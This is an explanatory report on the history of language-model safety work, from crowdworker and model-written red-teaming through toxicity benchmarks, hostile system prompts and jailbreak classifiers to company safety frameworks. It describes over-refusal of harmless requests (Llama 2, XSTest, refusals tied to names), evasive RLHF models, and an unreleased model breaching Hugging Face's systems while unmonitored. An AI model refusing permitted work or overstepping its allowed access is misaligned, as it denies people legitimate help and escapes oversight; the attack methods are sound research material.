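### What a crowdworker can judge

Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective. This is a reasonable way to study insults, because an insult harms through the reaction it causes. Ordinary readers' reactions are therefore direct evidence of harm, and readers can judge an insult from the text alone.

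Even so, people often disagreed about how successful an attack was. Three reviewers rated the 1,000 attacks again, and the team measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.32 between the reviewers and the original attackers on the five-point scale, and 0.55 among the reviewers alone when the team reduced the ratings to success or failure.

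Instructions for making a weapon are different because whether they work depends on chemistry or engineering, not on how anyone feels about them. Suppose a model gives two answers to a request for bomb-making instructions. One is a confident list of steps that could never work, and the other is a vague reply containing one correct and crucial detail. A worker who knows no chemistry will probably mark the confident list as more harmful. The preference model then learns to associate danger with a confident tone.

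Anthropic did not know what expertise its workers had. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how people without knowledge of weapons or chemistry could evaluate answers about bombs or methamphetamine. Workers also missed errors that were much easier to check. Bai and colleagues report that workers often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have detected with a single click. A preference model trained on such choices strongly favoured a fluent but inaccurate account of American presidential elections over an admission of ignorance.

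Crowdworkers' lack of specialist knowledge matters less for teaching a model to refuse than for finding out how dangerous it is. They can recognise a request for a bomb without training in chemistry, so they can supply plenty of examples of requests that a model should refuse. But they may overlook a dangerous question that sounds like routine laboratory work, and their ratings can't show whether an answer would bring an attacker closer to a weapon. Ganguli and colleagues suggested asking specialist organisations to test models in their own fields, and OpenAI and Anthropic soon had experts test GPT-4 and Claude for weapons risks.

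### Attacks written by another model

Crowdworkers are also slow and expensive. Perez, Huang and colleagues had already tried to replace them at DeepMind in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They had one language model write half a million questions by continuing a list, then put the questions to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7 per cent, as offensive. They trained the classifier themselves, on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, because Perspective and similar tools ignored the earlier conversation and performed poorly.

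Reinforcement learning made the attacks more effective but less varied. When Perez and colleagues rewarded the questioning model for drawing out offensive replies, its success rate rose above 40 per cent. By then 78 per cent of its questions contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot responded offensively when asked what it would do if it were invisible.

The same method uncovered other harms. Of the replies to the original half a million questions, 1,709 repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. When the questions asked for a phone number, about 3 per cent of replies included one, and in one case the chatbot gave a hospital's number as its own. The team also had a model generate names of social groups, to find biases that nobody had thought to test for. The chatbot was offensive more often about white men than about Jains or Sufi Muslims.

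Each of these searches needed an automatic way to recognise a failure. A classifier can detect insults, a text search can find copied passages, and a simple pattern can match phone numbers. No comparable tool could check whether instructions for a weapon would work. Perez and colleagues warn that an inaccurate classifier will miss whole types of failure, and asking more questions does not help find harms the classifier can't recognise.

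### Evasive answers and written principles

Some of Anthropic's early RLHF models, trained on the crowdworkers' choices, recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure, and others kept saying that they couldn't answer. Bai and colleagues traced this to the way they had collected the data. A model could get a good harmlessness score by flatly refusing, which is much easier to learn than giving a useful answer. Workers also always continued from the more harmful reply, so the later turns of a conversation rarely contained a thoughtful response to a bad request for the model to learn from.

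The researchers wanted something closer to a hostage negotiator, who keeps talking and tries to change the other person's mind. In December 2022 Anthropic described a way to get there in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). It replaced human judgements of harm with 16 written principles for each of two stages of training:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a red-teaming prompt, usually in a harmful way.
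2. The researchers have it criticise the answer in the light of a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite it. They repeat this four times.
3. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model chooses between them according to a principle.
5. These choices train a preference model, together with human choices about helpfulness, and reinforcement learning follows as before.

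In one example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends VeryEasyHack, an app that does not exist. The criticism is that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and the rewritten answer advises against it. The training treats useless advice exactly as it would treat advice that worked. This is sensible for teaching good conduct, but it doesn't show how much the model could help a hacker.

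Crowdworkers judged the resulting models more harmless than the RLHF models, and the new models were almost never evasive. Part of the improvement came from new instructions to the workers, who were told to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply when both were equally harmless. The RLHF models had learned from workers without that instruction. With too much training, the new models became preachy or added stock reassurances that the user was valued and cared for.

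Written principles are easier to inspect than tens of thousands of individual choices, and a developer can change them without hiring anyone to label new data. But the principles did not define harm. Under one of them, the model had to pick the less harmful answer by choosing the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would give. An instruction for rewriting answers listed racist and sexist content alongside dangerous and illegal content. The model interpreted these words based on its earlier training, so its interpretation replaced the workers'. The workers still influenced the choice of topics, because they had written 42,496 of the red-teaming prompts, and a model generated the other 140,000 or so from examples.

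Bai, Kadavath and colleagues called their selection of principles ad hoc and thought a wider group of people should write future versions. They also began to mention more serious dangers. They used the example of a user asking how to make anthrax to explain why a model trained only for helpfulness became more harmful over time. DeepMind's taxonomy from a year earlier had not mentioned biological weapons.

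### When does an attack succeed?

Researchers now usually summarise red-teaming with an attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce a harmful answer, but four years after Anthropic's experiments they still disagree about what counts as harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the model judging the answers.

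Wan and colleagues applied eight common evaluators to the same 1,040 answers from two of Meta's models. The evaluators included a search for refusal phrases, three safety classifiers and several sets of instructions for GPT-4o. All eight agreed on 928 answers, nearly all of which were failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that a human annotator considered successful attacks.

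The annotator found little difference between the two models, with success rates of 4.2 and 5.0 per cent. OpenAI's moderation classifier put them at 3.5 and 7.7 per cent, which would make the second model look much less safe. Most of the extra answers it flagged were refusals, which it apparently flagged because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Another classifier ranked the models in the opposite order, though that difference may have been due to chance. The human labels came from one person and are only a reference point. Larger differences were more robust, as all eight evaluators found one method of attack far more effective than another.

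Choosing a more consistent evaluator would not be enough. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have to decide what they want to measure before they compare success rates. They point out that a researcher could define a harmful answer as one containing the word "hibiscus", which would be perfectly precise but would not measure safety. They also note that most studies equate safety with refusing.

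A success rate can measure whether the model did as the user asked or whether its answer could cause harm, and Wan and colleagues separate the two. Their own annotator counted a fake news story as a successful attack only if it could plausibly do damage, but counted an answer about weapons or hacking if it supplied steps, even ones that would not work. By the rule for hacking, the recommendation of VeryEasyHack would probably count as a successful attack. A test of whether a model gives criminals real help would have to count it as a failure, and would need an evaluator who knows enough about hacking to recognize that the advice would not work.

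## Had trained assistants solved toxicity by 2023?

Anthropic's workers had rated insults and robbery plans on a single scale of harm, but developers kept publishing separate toxicity scores for their assistants. By mid-2023 the best scores were close to zero, but researchers who gave the assistants hostile instructions, or looked for prejudice in polite answers, got much worse results.

### From InstructGPT to GPT-4

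OpenAI's early results in reducing toxicity with RLHF were modest. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 on example answers and rankings from a team of 40 contractors to produce InstructGPT. To measure toxicity, they had both models continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the text with Perspective. When they added an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two models were about equally toxic, and human raters agreed. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

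The training seems to have made the model better at following instructions of any kind. It did not reduce bias on two tests of gender and other social stereotypes. Another version, trained only on the example answers, was the least toxic, but its text fit the prompts least well. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it may have written very short or garbled continuations.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 more directly to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used GPT-4 itself to sort answers, following a written marking guide, into types such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content and a safe answer. OpenAI then rewarded the model in training for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. On RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 per cent of the time, compared with 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5, an earlier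 model used in ChatGPT.

Those figures are shares of all outputs. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead measured toxicity probability, again with 25 continuations per prompt. It tested several OpenAI models on about 1,200 non-toxic prompts and 1,200 of the most provocative toxic ones, then repeated the test on the newer models with instructions that encouraged them to be offensive.

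| Model | Instructions | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest version | None | 31% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | Ordinary | 1.2% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | Ordinary | 0.3% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Hostile | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | Hostile | 100% | 100% |

Under ordinary instructions, only about four of the 1,200 non-toxic prompts led GPT-4 to produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, compared with about 370 for GPT-3. Gehman and colleagues had measured a higher rate for GPT-3 in 2020. Perspective's retraining may explain some of that difference, but not the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 within one study. This result is probably the best evidence that trained assistants had solved the problem as researchers had defined it in 2020.

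### Meta's near-zero score

Meta tested its Llama 2 models on *ToxiGen* (2022), a collection of more than 274,000 machine-written sentences about 13 minority groups, with equal numbers of toxic and harmless sentences for each group. Human readers mistook 90.5 per cent of a sample for human writing. In Meta's version of the test, a model continues text from the collection, and a classifier decides whether the continuation is toxic.

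Before fine-tuning, the largest Llama 2 model wrote toxic continuations 24.60 per cent of the time, according to *Llama 2* (2023). The rate was 0.01 per cent for the chat version and 0.20 per cent for ChatGPT. Two openly available assistants, from the Falcon and MPT families, had rates of 7.89 and 16.33 per cent respectively.

Meta had chosen not to filter its training data aggressively, partly because filters can remove text about some demographic groups, as Welbl and colleagues had found. Its researchers also observed that models trained on less filtered data needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. A developer could apparently leave more of the web in the training data and train the model to behave safely afterwards, which would avoid much of the damage that earlier detoxification had done.

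Everyday requests gave similar results. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) reports average toxicity scores of 0.031 for 672 humanities prompts and 0.018 for 2,353 science and technology prompts, and no answer in either group scored above 0.373. Requests for an insult, including ones phrased as a language exercise, still consistently produced one. Some high scores were false alarms, as when a user asked for a better word than "stupid".

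### Personas and hostile instructions

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can write a system prompt, a set of instructions that applies to the whole conversation and that users don't usually see. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) used the system prompt to have ChatGPT speak as one of 90 characters, including politicians, athletes, dictators and unnamed types such as "a bad person". The team collected over half a million outputs and scored them with Perspective.

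Most of the requests were for something negative about a country, religion, profession or other subject. With no persona, ChatGPT's toxicity score averaged 0.11, and it complied with only 13 per cent of the requests used to measure its willingness to be toxic. As "a bad person", it scored 0.62 and complied with 96 per cent. Dictator personas averaged 0.40 and businesspeople 0.15. These scores are somewhat inflated because Deshpande and colleagues kept the most toxic of several answers to each request. When ChatGPT only had to continue sentences from the web, the dictators' average was 0.16, not far above the 0.09 without a persona, but "a bad person" still scored 0.42.

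The hostile instructions in *DecodingTrust* were more direct and had a greater effect, making both assistants more toxic than GPT-3 had been without any safety training. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.91 on non-toxic prompts, compared with 0.76. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 followed the instructions more precisely. InstructGPT had shown the same weakness a year earlier.

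Abuse that a model writes on request can harm other people, even if the person who asked for it has little to complain about. The person who writes the system prompt is often not the person who reads the answer, so a customer of a company's chatbot could receive insults they never requested. Anyone who wants to harass others could also use the model to write the messages. Askell and colleagues' definition of harmlessness, which OpenAI had adopted for InstructGPT, doesn't make an exception for requested abuse.

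### A low score can come from silence

Refusals also lower a toxicity score. If a model refuses a share r of the prompts, and a share t of its remaining answers are toxic, its score is

toxic share = (1 − r) × t

A model that refuses 99 prompts in 100 and insults somebody in one of every ten answers would score 0.1 per cent on Meta's test, half of ChatGPT's figure. The score alone can't distinguish this model from one that answers every prompt and is almost always civil.

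*Llama 2* reports that safety training sometimes "goes too far" and makes the assistant refuse harmless requests, a problem researchers call over-refusal. Meta estimated that this happened on about 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests, but found a much higher rate on 210 harmless requests written to look dangerous, such as one for a recipe called Christmas Crack.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a more systematic test, with 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others ask about violence in a video game or a historical event. The test also includes 200 similar questions that are unsafe, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Three of the researchers classified each answer as a full refusal, a partial refusal or an attempt to help.

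| Model | Full refusals of safe questions | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with Meta's original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, without it | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral, without a safety prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral, with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill a character in the game Call of Duty. Röttger and colleagues think such models react more to words like "kill" than to the meaning of the sentence, much as Jigsaw's early classifier had reacted to "gay". Meta stopped recommending the system prompt after Röttger's team and others criticised it. The Mistral model rarely refused a safe question, but without a safety prompt it also answered very unsafe ones.

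GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe questions and answered nearly all of the safe ones, except those about fictional characters' private details, so its low toxicity score probably doesn't come from refusing everything that looks risky. Llama 2's refusal rates are far higher than an ordinary user would have seen, because the researchers wrote every question to provoke a refusal.

Over-refusal does more harm when it depends on who a sentence is about. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) used stereotypes from ToxiGen to write harmless sentences for Llama models to complete. Instead of naming groups, they used personal names associated with them. The largest Llama 2 chat model replied that it could not promote violence when the sentence was about Mohammed signing up his children for an activity, but suggested an art class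 when it was about John.

That model refused 44 per cent of the prompts, and in 9 per cent its explanation was harmful. A classifier of the type Meta had used rated none of the outputs as toxic, because the refusals were polite. The older Llama 1, which rarely refused, gave openly harmful answers to 6 per cent. The Llama 2 model of the same size gave almost no openly harmful answers but made harmful refusals in 3 per cent of cases. The training therefore reduced harm at that size, but by much less than the toxicity score implied.

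A similar problem appeared in newer models. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, the openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user was introduced as a Black man. When the request was written in African American English instead, refusals fell almost to zero, but the answers were more negative, especially on politics and religion. Haq and Saldías wrote the dialect requests with a language model's help, so real speakers might get different results. Still, the models seem to have learned caution around the word "Black" that did not extend to African American English.

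### Prejudice that raters don't see

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for prejudice in models that had learned to speak well of Black people. They adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and describe each speaker. They gave a model a tweet in African American English or standard American English, without telling it the writer's race, and measured which adjectives it was likely to use for the writer. One set paired 2,019 tweets with translations into the other dialect, so that only the dialect differed within each pair.

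When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its leading adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant", but for writers of African American English they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". To see what human feedback had changed, they compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, using people's ratings of each adjective from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from −0.22 to 1.05 for direct questions, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 for dialect, a change small enough to be chance. The gap between what the model said about Black people and what it associated with their dialect more than doubled because its direct descriptions became more positive. The two models probably differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

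The researchers then had models make hypothetical decisions. The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where a defendant's words were the only evidence, they favoured conviction in 68.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 62.1 per cent for standard English. For murderers, they favoured a death sentence over life in prison in 27.7 and 22.8 per cent of cases respectively. No court decides this way, and the experiment doesn't measure how often real decisions go wrong. But employers use language models to sort job applications, where a small preference repeated across thousands of people could matter.

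RLHF has trouble with this kind of harm because raters usually judge the answers to one request at a time. A suggestion that somebody would make a good cook seems harmless on its own. Raters can see the prejudice only if they also see that the model suggested "professor" when the same person wrote in standard English. Toxicity classifiers have the same limitation because they score one text at a time.

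The bias persisted in later models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models from 2024 to rate tweets for intelligence, politeness and ten other traits. The models rated African American English worse, and the gap grew when they rated both dialect versions of a tweet together, as a model might compare job candidates when ranking them. Training one of the models to give both versions equal ratings reduced the gap for some traits, but the improvement was inconsistent when it rated the tweets side by side. The best assistants of 2026 are much more capable than these three models and may do better.

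Popular chatbots also repeat older prejudices in mild language. *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* (Jeffay, 2026) describes a study by Michael Gilead and Gal Gutman in which chatbots were more likely to describe Jewish people as privileged and dominant, and less likely to describe them as warm.

### Languages other than English

Most of the evidence for near-zero toxicity came from English. Nearly 90 per cent of Llama 2's training data was English, while German, the next most common language that Meta identified, made up only 0.17 per cent. Over 350 people red-teamed the model, sometimes with prompts in other languages, but they looked only for harmful answers in English. Meta warned that the assistant's behaviour in other languages "remains fragile".

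The warning still applied to much newer assistants in July 2026, when the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published a comparison of chatbots' responses in English and Persian. It covered four platforms and 800 responses (Kener, 2026, *Чат-боты с ИИ не могут выявить антисемитизм на фарси*). The Jerusalem Post's *ADL: World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* reports that every chatbot was worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian. The result shows that safety training in one language had not fully carried over to another. It doesn't show that the chatbots insult people in Persian, because failing to recognise prejudice in a user's message is different from volunteering it.

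### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. Days earlier, xAI had added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company deleted posts and removed the line.

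xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed a change to the software around the model, which it said had been active for 16 hours. The change had brought back old instructions, including ones to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok had then echoed extremist views from users' posts. Microsoft's Tay had failed in much the same way in 2016.

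xAI said the underlying language model was not to blame. If so, that model could have passed a toxicity test under ordinary instructions on the morning of the incident. The experiments with personas had shown two years earlier how much a system prompt could change a chatbot's behavior, which is a good reason to retest a chatbot with each new set of instructions before releasing it to the public.

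xAI had not asked for praise of Hitler, but it had wanted a chatbot that offended some people. Other developers had mostly treated offence as a fault to remove. Critics returned to xAI's permissiveness when users made sexualised images with Grok.

### Four different claims

By 2023, it was fair to say that the best assistants had nearly solved toxicity for ordinary use in English. A GPT-4 user who asked normal questions was very unlikely to see an insult, and the model still answered questions on most sensitive subjects. The claim was weaker for Llama 2, because some of its good toxicity score came from declining to answer.

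Trained assistants had not solved toxicity by 2023 when users were hostile. Safety training had made abusive output less likely by default, but a few sentences of instruction could undo that, and better instruction-following made the problem worse.

Low toxicity scores are almost no evidence that a model lacks covert bias, since a biased decision can be worded politely. Developers who took the scores as evidence of fairness were relying on a test that could not detect such bias.

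The fourth claim, that developers would keep using these methods to prevent offence, is about what companies want. Training can make a model civil, but its owner can ask for something else, as Grok's owner did.

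## How did weapons and cyberattacks become the centre of company safety policy?

Assistants were becoming more knowledgeable as well as more polite. Crowdworkers who red-teamed earlier models could recognise a request for bomb-making instructions, but couldn't tell whether the instructions would work. In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to find out what people could do with GPT-4, which it released the following March. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* drew on more than 50 experts, including specialists in chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, and cybersecurity, as well as fairness, law, education and healthcare.

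### What the experts found in GPT-4

The experts tested whether GPT-4 could help with weapons by putting the same questions to it and to search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to find obscure public information and explain it to someone without scientific training. But many answers were too vague or impractical to use, longer ones contained more errors, and the experts could not get the model to design new biochemical substances. An attacker would also need materials and equipment that are hard to obtain.

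GPT-4 was less useful to a hacker. It could draft phishing emails and explain flaws in short pieces of code, but it was bad at writing exploits, the programs that use such flaws to break into systems.

This was modest evidence, because the system card doesn't say how many questions were asked or how much time was saved on average. OpenAI also noted that the exercise did not assess how likely anyone was to use the model for a weapon. The results were still a good reason to keep testing, since later models would probably be able to answer more questions and make fewer mistakes. One tester told Murgia (2023) that GPT-4 would help everyone do chemistry faster, with a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry". OpenAI trained the released version to refuse direct requests of this kind.

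OpenAI's choice of testers may have influenced which risks it worried about. The company acknowledged that its recruiting favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". But it also consulted experts on fairness, and weapons and cybersecurity were only two of the 12 subjects it listed, which also included bias, privacy and overreliance. Companies narrowed their focus later, when they decided which risks could delay a release.

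### Three companies write frameworks

In July 2023 Anthropic described a similar exercise in *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information from its models. The models sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though not often in most of the areas tested. Anthropic thought the models could pose a real danger within two or three years without countermeasures. It published few details because a full account might help an attacker, so outsiders could not check much of the finding.

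Two months later Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the major frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed.

| Company | First version | Hazards in the first version | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Catastrophic misuse, such as biological weapons; models that can copy themselves and survive unaided | New threshold for automating AI research (October 2024); complete rewrite (February 2026); version 3.4 (July 2026) |
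| OpenAI | December 2023 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy | New list of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement (April 2025); further rewrite announced (August 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, automated AI research | New category for harmful manipulation (September 2025) |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Anthropic and OpenAI have since concentrated on chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for these two, and OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research.

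The three frameworks follow roughly the same procedure:

1. The company chooses a hazard, such as biological weapons.
2. It describes a threat scenario, including who might attack, what skills they have and where a model would help them.
3. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would make that scenario much more likely.
4. It tests each new model to see how close it comes to the threshold.
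5. If the model reaches the threshold, or the company can't rule out that it has, the company applies stronger safeguards.

The last step matters because it is easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. When a model fails a test, the testers may not have known how to get the best out of it. In an October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The review, which is on the company's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), also found that one round of tests had finished three days late. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk.

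OpenAI's 2025 version added five conditions for choosing hazards, and The Decoder reported that a risk must meet all of them. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before such models, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. A pandemic started with a model's help would easily qualify, but an insult would not. Prejudice in hiring would also fail because, although it may hurt many people, it does so gradually and an employer can correct it.

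### How Anthropic activated ASL-3

Anthropic calls its groups of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Until May 2025, all of its models had ASL-2 safeguards. ASL-3 safeguards were required for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

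On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had not determined whether the model had passed the capability threshold that requires them. It could clearly rule this out for earlier models but not for Opus 4, so it chose to apply the safeguards while it continued to study the question. The decision therefore isn't evidence that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon. Researchers call such help uplift, and how much of it any model provides remains a separate question.

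ASL-3 has two parts. The deployment standard is meant to stop users from getting help with CBRN weapons, and the security standard is meant to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Someone with a stolen copy could run it without the company's filters. Toxicity work had no equivalent of the security standard, because few people would steal a model to generate toxic text.

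Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model. In the changelog, Anthropic explains that the scenario depends on large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It argues that this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. The argument fits the scenario, but Anthropic lowered the standard just before it had to meet it and needed no outside approval to do so.

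### Filtering for danger

A toxicity filter scores any text for signs of rudeness, while the ASL-3 classifiers look only for a small set of dangerous subjects, however politely the user asks. They examine both the request and the answer and update their score as the model writes, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an early version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden subjects, had a model generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on the examples. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86 per cent succeeded against an unguarded Claude model and 4.4 per cent against a guarded one. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation required by almost a quarter.

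Even such a small rise in refusals means 3,800 more false alarms per million ordinary requests. If ten of those million requests came from people trying to build a weapon, a company that caught all ten would still refuse about 380 harmless requests for every dangerous one. Hardly any developer would accept that to prevent rude jokes, but it may be worth it if one missed answer could contribute to thousands of deaths. Companies also have a strong reason to keep the list of subjects short, since each addition brings more false alarms.

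Some people, such as vaccine scientists, have good reasons to ask forbidden questions. Anthropic's plan for ASL-3, published in October 2024, lets approved organisations use the model with looser filters after the company has checked their trustworthiness and the purpose of their work. The company can then consider who is asking, which Perspective could not do, but researchers have to apply for access and the company decides whose work is beneficial.

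The plan also included monitoring conversations after the model has answered. A small model scans them, and a stronger one examines anything suspicious. This can catch someone who spreads a project over many innocent-looking questions. If the company finds a new jailbreak, it retrains the classifiers.

Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and it aimed to build an automated system that could find them at least as well as all those outsiders combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it reached this goal in October 2026, after comparing the system with the results of contests it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic set the goal and graded the result itself, though the contests gave it an outside standard.

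None of these safeguards works once anyone can download a model, because a user can leave out the filters. Developers who publish their weights can instead remove dangerous material from the data before training. This is probably easier for subjects that depend on rare facts than for hacking, which overlaps with ordinary programming. Like the toxicity filters, it can also remove harmless material.

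### Models that can break in

For the first two and a half years of these frameworks, companies had to activate their stronger safeguards mainly because of biological risks. Cyberattacks then became the more pressing problem. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software first.

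OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019 mostly because of guesses about misuse. This time Anthropic had test results, and the people with early access could use the delay to fix something. The delay was also short, as the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. A programmer whose harmless request triggers the filter still gets an answer, though probably a worse one, so a false alarm is less disruptive than it would be if the model refused.

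On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. After further tests, it confirmed on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. GPT-4 had struggled to write exploits even for flaws that experts had pointed out to it.

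OpenAI limited access to Astra's most powerful hacking tools. It warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Wrongly stopping an agent may interrupt a task that has been running for a long time, whereas a user can rephrase a question that a chatbot wrongly refuses.

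By then, an unreleased OpenAI model being tested had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This exposed a gap in the procedure, because no malicious customer was involved and safeguards that apply at release could not have helped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI paused some training and added monitoring that checks every token during training of its most capable models, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring takes about 20 per cent more computing power.

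OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building. It had apparently not published a replacement by early December 2026. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extended the company's rules to attempts to find new ways of breaking widely used encryption, a hazard that had received little attention in 2023.

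### Companies that set their own limits

The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that wants to sell it. At OpenAI, an internal group reviews the test results and safeguards, but it only makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. The company can also change the threshold, as it did when it removed persuasion from the framework.

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, which lets them do nothing without breaking a promise. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits. Most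 scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already listed, which is a serious weakness in policies built around a short list of hazards.

Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their standard is also partly their own, since it follows an earlier proposal by some of the same people. But a company that copied all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54 per cent, so the low marks don't just reflect an impossible standard. The bigger limitation is that they scored written promises, and a company may do more or less than it has promised.

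They also found that some promises had become weaker without a clear justification. The most important case since then is Anthropic's rewrite two months later, although the company did give its reasons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It commits to delaying its most capable models only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its leading competitors have strong safeguards.

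Anthropic argues in its defence that the danger depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on, it says, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The problem is real, but every company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, standards fall everywhere. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly.

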